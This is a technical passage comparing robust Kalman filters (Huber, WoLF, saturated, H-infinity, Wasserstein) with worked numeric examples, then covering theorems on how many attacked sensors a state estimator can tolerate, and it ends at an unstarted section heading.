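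A designer can also use Huber's idea to increase the sensor's assumed variance instead of shortening the innovation. *Performance Bounds and Robust Filtering for LEO Inter-Satellite Synchronization* (2026) does this by giving a reading $\tilde r$ standard deviations out a weight of $\delta/\tilde r$, where $\delta = 1.5$. A reading 300 standard deviations out gets a weight of 0.005, so its assumed variance rises 200-fold. But its assumed standard deviation rises only about 14-fold, so the reading still counts as 21 standard deviations out, and the paper concludes that Huber weighting alone is not enough for such spikes. In the random-walk example, a reading like this would move the estimate by about 3, compared with 300 in the ordinary filter, but that is still three times the filter's typical error. The paper's filter therefore rejects extreme readings first and applies Huber weights to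 the rest.

Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, use a weight that falls faster. Their weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) multiplies the log-likelihood of each reading by a squared weight $W^2$ before combining it with the prediction. For a linear filter this amounts to replacing $R$ with $R/W^2$, and the rest of the update stays the same. One of their weights is the inverse multi-quadratic:

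$$W^2 = \left(1 + \frac{\|\Delta y_t\|^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1}$$

With a scale of $c = 4$, an innovation of 20 gives $W^2 = 1/26$. The assumed sensor variance rises from 2 to 52, the gain falls to 2/54, and the estimate moves by 0.74. The largest shift any reading can cause is 1.4, at an innovation of about 5.7. Larger innovations have less effect, and an innovation of 200 moves the estimate by only 0.08.

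WoLF also widens its covariance. After the innovation of 20, its variance is 1.93 instead of 1, because the update gives the reading almost no weight. A filter that only clips the innovation would still have a variance of 1.

### What the guarantee covers

Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that the influence of a single reading on WoLF is bounded. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief after a genuine reading and the belief after an arbitrary false one in its place. For the ordinary and extended Kalman filters, this divergence grows without limit as the false reading gets larger. For WoLF, it stays finite if both $W$ and $W^2\|y_t\|$ remain bounded, which holds for the weight above and for a weight that drops from 1 to 0 at a threshold.

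The theorem bounds the effect of one false reading, assuming everything before it is fixed. It does not limit the combined effect of many false readings, each of which may move the estimate a little. Even one reading's effect can be too large for the task, since the bound depends on $c$ and on the filter's uncertainty at the time.

### When the jump was real

All of these rules treat a large innovation as a bad reading, so they can reject a real change in the state, as the PX4 filter did with a change in height. The survey *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving* (Werner, 2025) distinguishes outliers in the readings from outliers in the state, which carry over into all later states. Duran-Martin and colleagues name state outliers as a limitation of WoLF.

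Suppose the object in the example really did jump by 20 and that all later readings are accurate. The filter that rejects at three standard deviations ignores the first reading. Each rejection leaves it more uncertain, because the prediction step adds 1 to its variance and no correction takes any away. After $n$ rejections the innovation variance is $4 + n$, so the filter accepts an innovation of 20 only when

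$$3\sqrt{4 + n} \ge 20, \qquad \text{that is, when } n \ge 40.4$$

It therefore ignores 41 correct readings. By then the gain has risen to 0.96, so the next reading removes nearly all of the error. If the readings contain random noise, the filter will often accept one sooner.

The table compares each rule's protection against one false reading with its delay after a real jump. It also shows how much each rule increases the expected squared error of a single update when the sensor is working normally, with purely Gaussian noise.

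| Rule | Shift caused by one false innovation of 20 | Readings needed to get within 2 after a real jump of 20 | Extra squared error on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Clipping at three standard deviations | 3 | 7 | 0.04% |
| WoLF with $c = 4$ | 0.74 | 10 | 8% |
| Rejection at three standard deviations | 0 | 42 | 3% |

In this example, clipping loses almost no accuracy on clean data and recovers from a real jump nearly as fast as the ordinary filter, but it lets through more of a false reading than the other robust filters do. WoLF loses accuracy on clean data because it also reduces the weight of moderate innovations. A larger $c$ would reduce this loss but weaken the protection against false readings.

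The delay of 41 readings also depends on the test comparing the innovation with $S$, which grows with the filter's own uncertainty. Duran-Martin and colleagues' threshold version of WoLF instead compares it with the sensor noise $R$, which does not grow. If that threshold is also set at 6 in the example, the filter rejects the new position however uncertain it becomes, and recovers only if the object happens to move back. They report that the threshold version had a heavy tail of large errors in one of their tracking tests, which would be consistent with such a lockout, though there may be another cause.

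Later readings can help tell an outlier from a real jump, because separate outliers rarely agree with each other, whereas readings after a real jump all point to the same new position. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) combines WoLF with a method that tracks how long ago the system last changed. In a regression problem with both outliers and real changes, the version without WoLF's weighting divided the data into too many segments, evidently because it treated outliers as changes.

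### A filter that allows for both kinds of outlier

Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, try to handle false readings and real jumps in the same update. Their filter starts from the prediction, $\hat{x}^0 = \hat{x}_{t|t-1}$, and repeats the following step a small number of times:

$$\hat{x}^{k} = \hat{x}^{k-1} + K_t\,\mathrm{sat}_y\big(y_t - H\hat{x}^{k-1}\big) + (I - K_t H)\,\mathrm{sat}_x\big(\hat{x}^0 - \hat{x}^{k-1}\big)$$

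The function $\mathrm{sat}_y$ limits the pull of a bad reading by clipping the difference between the estimate and the reading at $\lambda_y$ standard deviations of sensor noise. The function $\mathrm{sat}_x$ clips the difference between the estimate and the prediction at $\lambda_x$ standard deviations of prediction error, which limits the pull back towards a prediction that a sudden movement may have made outdated. In the first step the estimate still equals the prediction, so $\mathrm{sat}_x$ has no effect, and a filter that runs only one step protects only against bad readings.

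The method approximately minimises the sum of two Huber losses, one for the distance from the prediction and one for the distance from the reading. Yang and Boyd prove that the steps converge to the minimum, but recommend stopping after two. A version with a fixed gain needs no matrix inversion while it runs, so it suits small onboard computers.

The filter was tested in two simulations, a vehicle moving in a plane and a chain of three chemical reactors. One reading in ten had noise with a hundred times the normal variance, and one disturbance in ten was unusually strong. Each robust filter's settings were chosen on a separate run, based on how well the filter predicted the next readings, without using the true states. The table shows the typical error over all state variables on a single test run of 1,000 steps.

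| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| WoLF | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Saturated filter, one step | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated filter, two steps | 3.19 | 1.25 |
| Exact minimum of the two Huber losses | 3.15 | 1.56 |

When Yang and Boyd removed the outliers from the test data, the two-step filter's error was 7% larger than the Kalman filter's in the vehicle simulation (1.50 compared with 1.40) and 15% larger in the reactor simulation (0.78 compared with 0.68). Taking longer steps reduced the error with outliers by another 1% to 3%, but on clean data it made the error 19% and 35% larger than the Kalman filter's.

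The improvement over the Kalman filter probably overstates the value of robustness, because that filter seems to have used the normal sensor variance. In the vehicle test, the normal variance was 5, but the average variance including outliers was 54.5. A Kalman filter set to 54.5 would have given the readings less weight and been a stronger baseline.

The two-step filter's settings are also odd. In both simulations the search selected $\lambda_x = 0.10$, the smallest value available, so an even smaller one might have done better. With such a low limit, the prediction has hardly any influence after the first step. If the vehicle settings ($\lambda_x = 0.10$, $\lambda_y = 1.8$) are applied to the random-walk example, an innovation of 20 moves the estimate by 1.3 after one step and 2.5 after two, but by 19.9 if the steps continue to convergence. The protection therefore comes from stopping early.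 For an ordinary innovation of 2, the two-step filter moves the estimate by 1.4 instead of 1, so it gives too much weight to normal readings. This may explain some of its loss on clean data.

### What the other comparisons show

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF on an object moving in two dimensions, in 500 simulated runs of 1,000 steps. In one version, the sensor noise had such heavy tails that its variance was barely finite. In the other, one reading in twenty was twice the true position. They compared WoLF with a filter that estimates whether each reading is an outlier and with one that re-estimates the noise covariance at each step. With heavy-tailed noise, both of these filters did about as badly as the Kalman filter, and WoLF followed the object more closely. With doubled positions, WoLF and the filter that checks for outliers both worked, but WoLF took about as long as the Kalman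 filter and the other took 3.7 times as long.

In this comparison, the team chose each method's settings by minimising its error on the first run, which requires knowing the true state. A robot's designer would need a reference instrument or a simulation to do the same. All the runs contained corrupted readings, so they do not measure how much accuracy WoLF loses on clean data.

Another test used a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables, where each reading had a one in a thousand chance of being replaced by the value 100. With a well-chosen threshold, a clipping filter performed almost identically to one version of WoLF. But the clipping filter's error was more sensitive to the threshold, because clipping still lets part of every outlier affect the estimate. If a designer cannot tune the threshold on representative data, this sensitivity may matter more than the lowest error the filter can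 achieve.

A filter still needs to be robust even if its noise model was fitted with a robust method. *Outlier detection in state-space models using mean-shift penalisation* (2025) compares several ways of fitting a model to contaminated data and then estimating states from new data that also contain outliers. With 15% contamination, the classical fit estimated the variances of the two sensor errors at about 2.3 and 2.2, because it counted outliers as noise. The robust fit set the outliers aside and estimated both variances at about 0.4. It gave the best results of any practical method when combined with a rejection rule, ahead of Huber-type and trimmed filters. But it did worse than the classical fit when used with an ordinary Kalman filter, because the small variances led the filter to apply a high gain to new outliers.

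### Filters for a wrong noise model

The second family is designed for cases where the designer's values for $Q$ and $R$ are wrong, or where errors are not independent over time. These filters use the gain that performs best under the worst conditions in some set. They remain linear in the innovation, so an outlier's influence is still unlimited.

An H-infinity filter (written $H_\infty$) makes no assumption about the probability of different disturbances. It treats them as arbitrary sequences and guarantees that the total error stays within a fixed multiple of their total size. For the random walk, with $e_t$ the error of the estimate and $P_0$ the initial variance, the guarantee is

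$$\sum_t e_t^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\left(\frac{e_0^2}{P_0} + \sum_t \frac{w_t^2}{Q} + \sum_t \frac{v_t^2}{R}\right)$$

The designer chooses $\gamma$, and a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee. The filter predicts and corrects as usual, with a gain of $K_t = P_t^-/(P_t^- + R)$, but updates its variance differently:

$$\frac{1}{P_t} = \frac{1}{P_t^-} + \frac{1}{R} - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}, \qquad P_{t+1}^- = P_t + Q$$

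The last term in the first equation, which vanishes as $\gamma$ grows, makes the filter less certain than a Kalman filter. If $\gamma$ is too small, the right-hand side becomes zero or negative and the guarantee fails. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (2018), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a filter may diverge unless a similar condition holds at every step.

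In the example, the ordinary filter already satisfies the guarantee with $\gamma^2 = 3$. Lowering $\gamma^2$ to 2.1 raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.78, so the innovation of 20 moves the estimate by 15.6. As $\gamma^2$ approaches its lower limit of 2, the gain approaches 1 and the filter copies each reading. Higher gains make the filter considerably less accurate on clean data, with an average squared error of 1.32 at a gain of 0.78 and 2 at a gain of 1, compared with 1 for the Kalman filter.

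A Wasserstein filter takes a position between these two. The designer supplies a nominal noise distribution and a radius $\rho$, and the filter minimises the largest average squared error over all distributions within that distance. The type-2 Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square amount by which random samples from one distribution have to move to become samples from the other. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues apply this at each step to the joint distribution of the state and the reading, given the past. Their update is

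$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + S^\star_{xy}\,(S^\star_{yy})^{-1}\,\Delta y_t$$

where $S^\star$ is the joint covariance that would do the most harm. They prove that no estimator, linear or otherwise, has a lower worst-case error over the Gaussian distributions in the ball.

For a single state and reading, the worst-case root-mean-square error of a gain $K$ is

$$\sqrt{(1-K)^2 P^- + K^2 R} \;+\; \rho\sqrt{1 + K^2}$$

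The first term is the usual error, and the second is a penalty that allows for errors in the model. The filter chooses the $K$ that minimises the sum and carries the squared minimum forward as its variance. With $\rho = 0.5$, the penalty first lowers the gain in the example from 0.5 to 0.45. But the filter also computes a larger variance, which makes its next prediction less certain, and after several steps the gain settles at 0.62. The innovation of 20 then moves the estimate by 12.4, further than in the ordinary filter. On clean data, the filter computes an error variance of 3.1, while the true value is 1.07.

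This filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks when the noise model is wrong. When the designer set $Q$ to zero in the earlier example, the ordinary filter's error variance reached about 33 after 100 readings. With the same mistaken setting, the Wasserstein filter keeps its gain at 0.52 and its error variance at about 1.0. The radius of 0.5 happens to suit this case unusually well, but a radius of 0.1 still keeps the gain at 0.23 and the error variance at about 1.7.

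### Tests of the worst-case filters

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared their Wasserstein filter with the Kalman filter in 500 simulated runs of a system with two state variables, whose motion model contained an unknown error. When that error was large, the Wasserstein filter clearly outperformed the Kalman filter. When it was small and changed from step to step, the two performed about equally. The team reported results for the radius with the lowest error in each test, but a designer who doesn't know the true states might choose a worse one.

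Their method also treats each step separately and assumes the noise at different times is independent. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon* (Kargin, Malik and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction by placing the ball around the distribution of the entire noise sequence, which may be correlated over time in any way. The resulting filter is the Kalman filter when the radius is zero and approaches the $H_\infty$ filter as the radius grows.

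In 1,000 simulated runs of a tracking problem, the Kalman filter was the most accurate under ordinary independent noise, but the new filter did best under correlated noise and under the worst noise in the ball. Calculating the exact filter took 7.3 seconds for 50 time steps and 195 seconds for 100, while a steady-state version took 6.6 seconds regardless of length. This calculation happens before the filter starts, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The published version of this method estimates only one quantity at a time, such as position along one axis.

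*Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) adapts the idea to the non-linear motion and sensing of real robots. It uses a Wasserstein ball in an extended Kalman filter to cover the error of the local linear approximations as well as the uncertainty in the noise.

### Why a persistent bias gets through

In the earlier example, a sensor starts to read 4 too high and stays that way. The first innovation is typically about 4, or two standard deviations, so the rules that reject or clip at three standard deviations usually do nothing. WoLF gives the first few faulty readings less weight, so its estimate moves toward them more slowly. With all of these methods, the estimate ends up 4 too high.

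A sudden bias of 20 does trigger these rules, but it produces the same readings as a real jump of 20. The filter therefore adopts the false position after the recovery times in the earlier table, which are 7 readings with clipping, 10 with WoLF and 42 with rejection. A rule that never accepted the new readings would keep the bias out, but it would also permanently lose track of the object after a real jump.

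All these filters correct the estimate by some multiple of the innovation, so they stop correcting only when the innovation averages zero. If one sensor provides the only evidence about a quantity, this happens when the estimate matches the sensor's readings, including their bias. The weight or gain determines how quickly the estimate gets there.

Bias also limits the worst-case filters. It is the reason the $H_\infty$ guarantee in the example cannot go below $\gamma^2 = 2$. If the object stands still at position $b$ and the sensor reads $b$ too low, every reading is zero, just as for an object at zero with a perfect sensor. A filter that correctly estimates zero with the perfect sensor is therefore wrong by $b$ at every step with the biased one. The Wasserstein ball contains distributions with a shifted mean, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the most harmful distribution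 in the ball keeps the same mean and changes only the covariance. The resulting filter therefore has a different gain but no correction for bias.

### Robust updates and learned components

Researchers have so far only partly combined these methods with neural networks. In the clearest case, Duran-Martin and colleagues used a robust filter to train a small network, treating its weights as the state and updating them with each new example. They replaced one training value in ten with a random number between −50 and 50. WoLF was faster and more accurate than a standard gradient method, while the other robust filters took much longer. This approach could be useful for estimators that keep learning after deployment, because it limits how far one false reading can change the network. But the test used ordinary regression data and did not involve a robot.

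*A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents a learned filter and implements competing conventional filters, with rejection, soft weighting and Huber clipping each in a separate filter.

Unscented KalmanNet comes closer to a combination because its NoiseNet can raise the assumed sensor variance to up to fifty times the baseline. In the example, this held the estimate's movement to 0.4 for an innovation of 20, but an innovation of 2,000 would still move the estimate by 39. WoLF's weight has no equivalent limit and can keep falling toward zero as the innovation grows. A designer could apply it after NoiseNet, but both would then respond to the same innovation and would need tuning together.

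KalmanNet is harder to protect this way. It has no $S_t$, so a designer would have to set the clipping limit in metres instead of standard deviations, and a fixed limit would be wrong whenever the filter's real uncertainty changed. Clipping the innovation only in the final correction would not be enough, because the raw reading would still enter the network's memory through its other inputs.

When a network outputs both a position and its variance, an attack can corrupt both. In the earlier example of a crafted image, the pattern shifted the position by 3 and lowered the reported variance to 0.02. The innovation variance was then 2.02, so the shift was only 2.1 standard deviations and would pass a three-standard-deviation test. Yang and Boyd's rule scales the innovation by the sensor variance alone, which makes the same shift 21 standard deviations, and clipping at three would reduce the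 movement of the estimate to 0.4. However, the rule would also clip most accurate readings from a precise sensor whenever the prediction was uncertain, which is when those readings are most useful.

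## How many corrupted sensors or readings can any estimator withstand?

A robust filter eventually follows a persistent bias when only one sensor measures a quantity. If several sensors measure it, the estimator can compare them, and a theorem gives the exact number of false sensors it can tolerate. No algorithm, learned or not, can exceed this limit, because it depends on the information in the readings.

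### The theorem for noise-free linear systems

The theorem covers linear systems without noise:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = H x_t + a_t$$

The estimator is given the motion model $F$ and the sensor model $H$. The vector $a_t$ contains the errors that an attacker adds to the readings. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, allow these errors to be any size and to change over time in any way. Their only restriction is that the attacker can corrupt at most $s$ of the $p$ sensors, and these must stay the same throughout. The estimator is given $s$ but not which sensors are corrupted.

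A system is observable if two different starting states never produce the same readings. With $n$ state variables, $n$ readings from each sensor are enough to check this. The system is $s$-sparse observable if it stays observable after any $s$ sensors are removed. According to the theorem, an estimator can recover the state exactly despite any $s$ false sensors if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable.

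To see why this condition is enough, suppose that two states, $x$ and $x'$, could both explain the same readings. Under each explanation, at most $s$ sensors are false. The two groups of false sensors may differ, but together they contain at most $2s$ sensors. Every other sensor is accurate under both explanations, so it would give the same readings for $x$ as for $x'$. But the system is still observable from these other sensors, which means that different states give different readings. So $x$ and $x'$ must be the same state.

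To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that removing a certain set of $2s$ sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, $x$ and $x'$, produce the same readings on all the remaining sensors. Divide the removed sensors into groups A and B of $s$ sensors each, and consider a record in which group A's readings fit $x$ and group B's fit $x'$. This record could arise because the state is $x$ and group B is corrupted, or because the state is $x'$ and group A is corrupted. An estimator receives identical data in both cases, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one.

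If half of the sensors are corrupted, then $2s = p$, and removing $2s$ sensors leaves none. An estimator can therefore guarantee the right state only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted.

The state may be ambiguous even if the system would remain observable without the corrupted sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with five sensors, where the system stays observable after the removal of any three, but not of any four. Suppose that sensor 1 gives the same readings for two particular states, sensors 2 and 3 fit one of them, and sensors 4 and 5 fit the other. Either pair could be the false one, so two false sensors out of five are enough to make the state ambiguous.

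Mishra and colleagues also explain the theorem in terms of error-correcting codes. They treat each sensor's readings over the window as one symbol in a code word. If the system stays observable after any $\theta$ sensors are removed, the code words for two different states differ in at least $\theta + 1$ symbols. An attacker who changes at most $\theta$ symbols can't turn one valid word into another, so the estimator can detect the attack. Correcting $s$ changed symbols takes twice as much redundancy as detecting them, $2s \le \theta$, because the true word must remain the closest valid word to the one received.

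### The number of sensors is not the redundancy

Suppose a robot has three sensors that each measure its position along a street. Any one of them is enough to determine the position, so the system stays observable after any two are removed, and it can tolerate one false sensor. If two sensors read 50 m and one reads 60 m, the position is 50 m. If two sensors are false and both read 60 m, the majority reading is wrong.

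$s$ has to count every sensor that a single cause can falsify. Three satellite receivers on the same roof don't usefully satisfy the theorem for $s = 1$, because one spoofing signal can reach all three.

The delivery robot from earlier also has three sensors: a satellite receiver, a wheel odometer and an IMU. Suppose its receiver reads 20 m too far along the street throughout the window. The odometer and the IMU measure only movement, so they give the same readings whether the robot started at 50 m or at 70 m. All the readings therefore fit a robot that is 20 m further along. Removing just the receiver makes the absolute position unobservable, so the robot can't correct false receiver readings and can't always detect them.

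The same argument works for one quantity at a time, which gives different answers for the same robot:

| Quantity | Sensors that determine it | False sensors it can always detect | False sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, three position sensors | All three | 2 | 1 |
| Position, delivery robot | Receiver | 0 | 0 |
| Speed, delivery robot | Receiver, odometer | 1 | 0 |
| Change of speed, delivery robot | Receiver, odometer, IMU | 2 | 1 |

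These figures assume perfect readings. A real receiver that reports its position once a second, accurate to a few metres, can determine speed from successive positions but can barely detect small changes in speed.

The theorem also treats the starting position as unknown. A robot that knows where it started can add up its odometer readings and compare the result with the receiver's position. This check exposes a sudden jump of 20 m but gets weaker as odometer errors accumulate.

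In filters that use inertial readings to predict the motion, a false reading enters through the motion model instead of $y_t$. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorem to attackers who falsify up to $r$ inputs to the motion as well as $s$ sensors. After any $2s$ sensors are removed, the remaining readings must still determine the state, even if any $2r$ inputs are completely unknown. The paper deals with motor commands, but a false inertial reading enters the equations in the same way. Most or even all of the inertial readings can be false if the robot has accurate sensors for position and speed, because it can then ignore the inertial readings.

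### What noise changes

Noisy sensors always disagree a little, so an estimator can't look for the ones that match exactly. Mishra and colleagues solve this for Gaussian noise by running a separate Kalman filter on every group of $p - s$ sensors. They compare each group's readings over a long window with its filter's estimates, and use that group's estimate if the differences are no larger than the noise model allows.

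They also prove that this is the best possible guarantee. An attacker can make its $s$ sensors always report zero, so they carry no information. No estimator can then do better than a Kalman filter that uses only the other $p - s$ sensors, and the attacker may have corrupted the most useful ones. With high probability, the method's average squared error stays within any chosen margin of this limit if the window is long enough. The proof requires $2s$-sparse observability and a set of corrupted sensors that doesn't change over time. The attacker may know the whole model and all past noise, but not future noise.

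In the random-walk example, this protection makes the estimate less precise. Suppose three sensors measure the object's position, with independent errors of variance 4. A filter that uses all three has an error variance of 0.76, while one that uses only two has an error variance of 1, as in the earlier two-sensor example. The method always leaves out one sensor, so it has the larger error variance even when all three are accurate.

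Smaller false signals require a longer window. The difference between two of these sensors has a variance of 8, so the average of $N$ differences has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8/N}$. A constant bias of 4 in one sensor reaches four standard deviations after 8 readings, but a bias of 1 takes 128 readings. Smaller biases do less harm in the meantime, since a bias of 1 in one of two equally weighted sensors shifts the estimate by only 0.5. But the guarantee covers only the average over the window, so it doesn't rule out a large, brief error. A moving robot also has to act before the window is complete.

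A guarantee is also possible if the noise has a known bound instead of a known distribution. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, accept a group of sensors if a single state explains all its readings to within the noise bound $\|\Psi\|$. An attack whose total size is $\|E\|$ can pass this check only if

$$\|E\| \le \frac{2\,\|\Psi\|}{\sqrt{1-\Delta}}$$

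The constant $\Delta$ is below 1 for every $2s$-sparse observable system, and close to 1 if the other sensors barely constrain the state. An attack that passes can therefore cause only a limited error. (The published bound has $\sqrt{2}$ in place of 2. Its proof subtracts squared lengths, whereas the triangle inequality applies only to the lengths themselves.)

For example, suppose that three position sensors are accurate to within 1 m, and the robot is at 50 m. Two accurate sensors read 49 m and 51 m, and a false one reads 53 m. The readings of 51 m and 53 m are compatible, so an estimator that accepts the first compatible pair might choose their midpoint, 52 m. It would then be wrong by 2 m, twice the largest error that two accurate sensors can cause. The median of the three readings is never wrong by more than 1 m if only one sensor is false, because it always lies between the two accurate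 readings or equals one of them. With either method, an attacker can still introduce errors small enough to be indistinguishable from noise.

### The cost of finding the false sensors

With five sensors, two of them false, there are only ten groups of three to check. When Mishra and colleagues simulated this case, only one of the ten filters passed the test, the one using the three accurate sensors. With 15 sensors, five of them false, there are 3,003 groups of ten to check, and with 60 sensors, 20 of them false, there are about $4 \times 10^{15}$ groups of 40. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case.

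Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues reduce the search with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines a logic solver with numerical checks. The logic solver proposes a set of false sensors, and a least-squares calculation checks whether one state fits the readings from all the other sensors. If none does, the program looks for a small group of sensors whose readings contradict each other and adds the rule that at least one of them is false, which can eliminate many other proposals.

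Suppose three position sensors read 50, 50 and 60 m, and at most one of them is false. The solver first tests whether all three can be accurate, but sensors 1 and 3 conflict, so at least one of those two must be false. It then tests whether sensor 1 is the false one, but sensors 2 and 3 also conflict, so at least one of that pair must be false. Since at most one sensor is false, only sensor 3 satisfies both rules.

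In simulations, some with 60 sensors, these rules reduced the number of proposals about 50-fold on average, and 75-fold when the program also looked for groups of sensors that agreed, a step that requires more redundancy. The proven worst case improves only in some systems. With 15 sensors, seven of them false, and each able to determine the state alone, the worst case falls from 16,384 proposals to 105. With 60 sensors, 20 of them false, it is about $8 \times 10^{15}$ with or without the rules. Mishra and colleagues also found the SMT search about ten times faster than checking every group for 15 sensors, but their timing seems to exclude running the 3,003 filters.

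Another approach replaces the search with a convex optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time, but it loses the guarantee. In tests by Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, it was slower than the SMT search and gave several wrong answers. Half of the sensors were corrupted in those tests, so the theorem didn't guarantee the right answer for any method. The SMT search presumably succeeded because the simulated attacks weren't all consistent with the same false state.

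The team also tested the method on a model of a ground vehicle with one GPS receiver and two wheel encoders. The attacker falsified one encoder at a time with random noise, a growing offset or a replay of earlier speeds. The estimator identified the false encoder and kept the vehicle on its square path. This worked because the GPS receiver stayed accurate, and its readings alone determine position and, over time, speed. As with the delivery robot, a constant offset in the GPS readings would have made the vehicle's estimated position wrong with any estimator.

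### False readings at random times

So far, the attacker has had permanent control of some sensors, but it might instead control every sensor only some of the time. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, study this case for a linear system with known motion and sensor models and Gaussian noise. At each time step, the attacker gains control of the reading with probability $\eta$, which must be below one half. The attacker can replace these readings with any values and coordinate them over time. The filter isn't told which readings are false.

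Chen and colleagues compare their method with an oracle, an ideal estimator that knows which readings are false and skips them. This is a sensible standard because even the oracle can't recover the true path exactly from noisy readings. Let $L$ measure how badly an estimated path fits the accurate readings and the motion model, averaged over $T$ time steps, and let OPT be the oracle's value. For $\eta \le 0.49$, the method satisfies with high probability

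$$L(\hat{x}) - \text{OPT} \;\le\; C\,\eta\log\frac{1}{\eta}\left(m + d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\log\log T\right) + o(1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of readings per step, $d$ the number of state variables, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the motion noise and $\tau^2$ the variance of the sensor noise. The constant $C$ depends on the system, and the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. The system must be observable and stable, but only in a weak sense that allows a random walk and therefore a robot's position.

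This result applies to a complete recording. A second theorem covers a filter that uses only past readings, as a moving robot must. The filter's average squared error in predicting the next state exceeds the oracle's by an amount that shrinks as $\eta$ does but grows with $\log T$.

Both results go well beyond that of Duran-Martin and colleagues, who proved a limit on how much one false reading can affect their robust filter. Chen and colleagues show that truncating the Kalman filter's response can also work against many false readings, but only if the influence of the system's past states fades quickly. A robot's position doesn't meet this condition, because an error in the position estimate persists until a later reading corrects it.

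Chen and colleagues prove that strong guarantees are impossible if the attacker chooses when to strike rather than striking at random, because such an attacker could falsify a long unbroken run of readings and imitate a plausible movement. With random timing and $\eta = 0.3$, the chance that ten particular readings in a row are all false is about six in a million. GPS spoofing that lasts for several minutes and a printed pattern that stays in a camera's view for many frames don't fit this model. Occasional, unrelated detection errors fit it better. The paper is purely theoretical. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, but sum-of-squares optimisation methods like this one are often slow in practice.

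### Learning the motion model under attack

An engineer may also have to learn how the system moves from data recorded during an attack. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems*, study the system

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + B u_t + E w_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + D u_t$$

They know $H$ but have to learn $F$, $B$ and $D$ from random control inputs $u_t$ and the readings. The attack $w_t$ changes the motion, like a series of unexpected pushes, and the sensors report the result accurately and without noise. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover false readings.

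An attack can occur at each step with probability $p < 0.5$, and the attacker can base it on everything that has happened so far, but extremely large attacks must be very rare. The designer chooses the matrix $E$, which limits the directions of attack, for example by physically securing some components. Attacks in every direction $E$ allows must show up in the readings, and the effect of the latest attack must be distinguishable there from the lingering effects of earlier ones. The system must also be stable, so that the effect of a disturbance shrinks over time roughly like $\rho^t$ for some $\rho < 1$.

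Their method minimises the sum of the residuals' lengths instead of their squares, which gives large attacks less influence. It estimates a transformed version of the system's response to recent inputs, with an error proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{1-p}\right)^{s}\frac{1-p}{(1-\rho)(1-2p)}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the number of past steps over which the method can separate attack effects, not a number of sensors. A larger $s$ reduces the error only if $\rho < 1 - p$, and it requires much more data. Accurate learning therefore needs $p < \min\{0.5,\, 1-\rho\}$. If $\rho = 0.9$, attacks must occur in fewer than one step in ten. This condition excludes a robot's absolute position altogether, because a push that moves the robot 1 m leaves it 1 m away until something moves it back.

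Kim and Lavaei tested the method on a simulated system with 100 state variables and $\rho = 0.5$, with attacks in 10% or 30% of steps. It was more accurate than ordinary least squares at both rates. They then used the residuals from the 10% case to find stretches without attacks, and fitted the full response to those data alone. This worked when they required nine clean steps in a row and residuals below $10^{-6}$, but not with seven steps or a higher threshold. Real sensor noise would far exceed a threshold that low. Clean stretches also become rare as attacks become more frequent, with nine steps in a row free of attacks 39% of the time at a rate of 10% but only 4% at 30%.

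### When a neural network provides the measurement

The impossibility half of the sensor theorem still holds if a neural network replaces the matrix $H$. If two states, each with its own set of false sensors, produce identical readings, no network can tell the states apart. Training can only make it choose the state that was more common in its data. Mishra and colleagues point out that the whole theorem extends to noise-free non-linear systems, provided the readings of any $p - 2s$ sensors determine the state.

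It is hard to show that a real system meets this condition. For a linear system, a designer can check every combination of sensors with a finite calculation, because a given difference between two states changes the readings by the same amount everywhere. For a network that uses a camera, no comparable calculation covers every image the camera might record. Two positions may be easy to tell apart in one corridor and impossible to tell apart in another that looks the same from both ends.

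The theorem also assumes that an unattacked sensor follows its known model. A camera in unfamiliar light may work perfectly while its network outputs a position several metres off. The camera then counts as a false sensor under the theorem, even though nobody has attacked it. The same light can affect every camera on the robot at once, so the number of false sensors may exceed any limit the designer allowed for.

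Several networks that share one camera don't count as separate sensors. A network that combines several sensors into a single output also prevents the estimator from using their redundancy. If it outputs one position from a camera, a laser scanner and a satellite receiver, an SMT search can check only that position and can't identify which sensor gave a false reading.

The results for noisy systems also depend on assumptions about the noise. The tests by Mishra and colleagues need the correct noise covariance, which learned filters often estimated incorrectly outside their training conditions. Chen and colleagues assume that every uncorrupted reading has independent Gaussian noise with zero mean. A network with a consistent bias violates this assumption even without an attack, and its error occurs at every step rather than at random times.

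## Can a false signal move the estimate without setting off an alarm?

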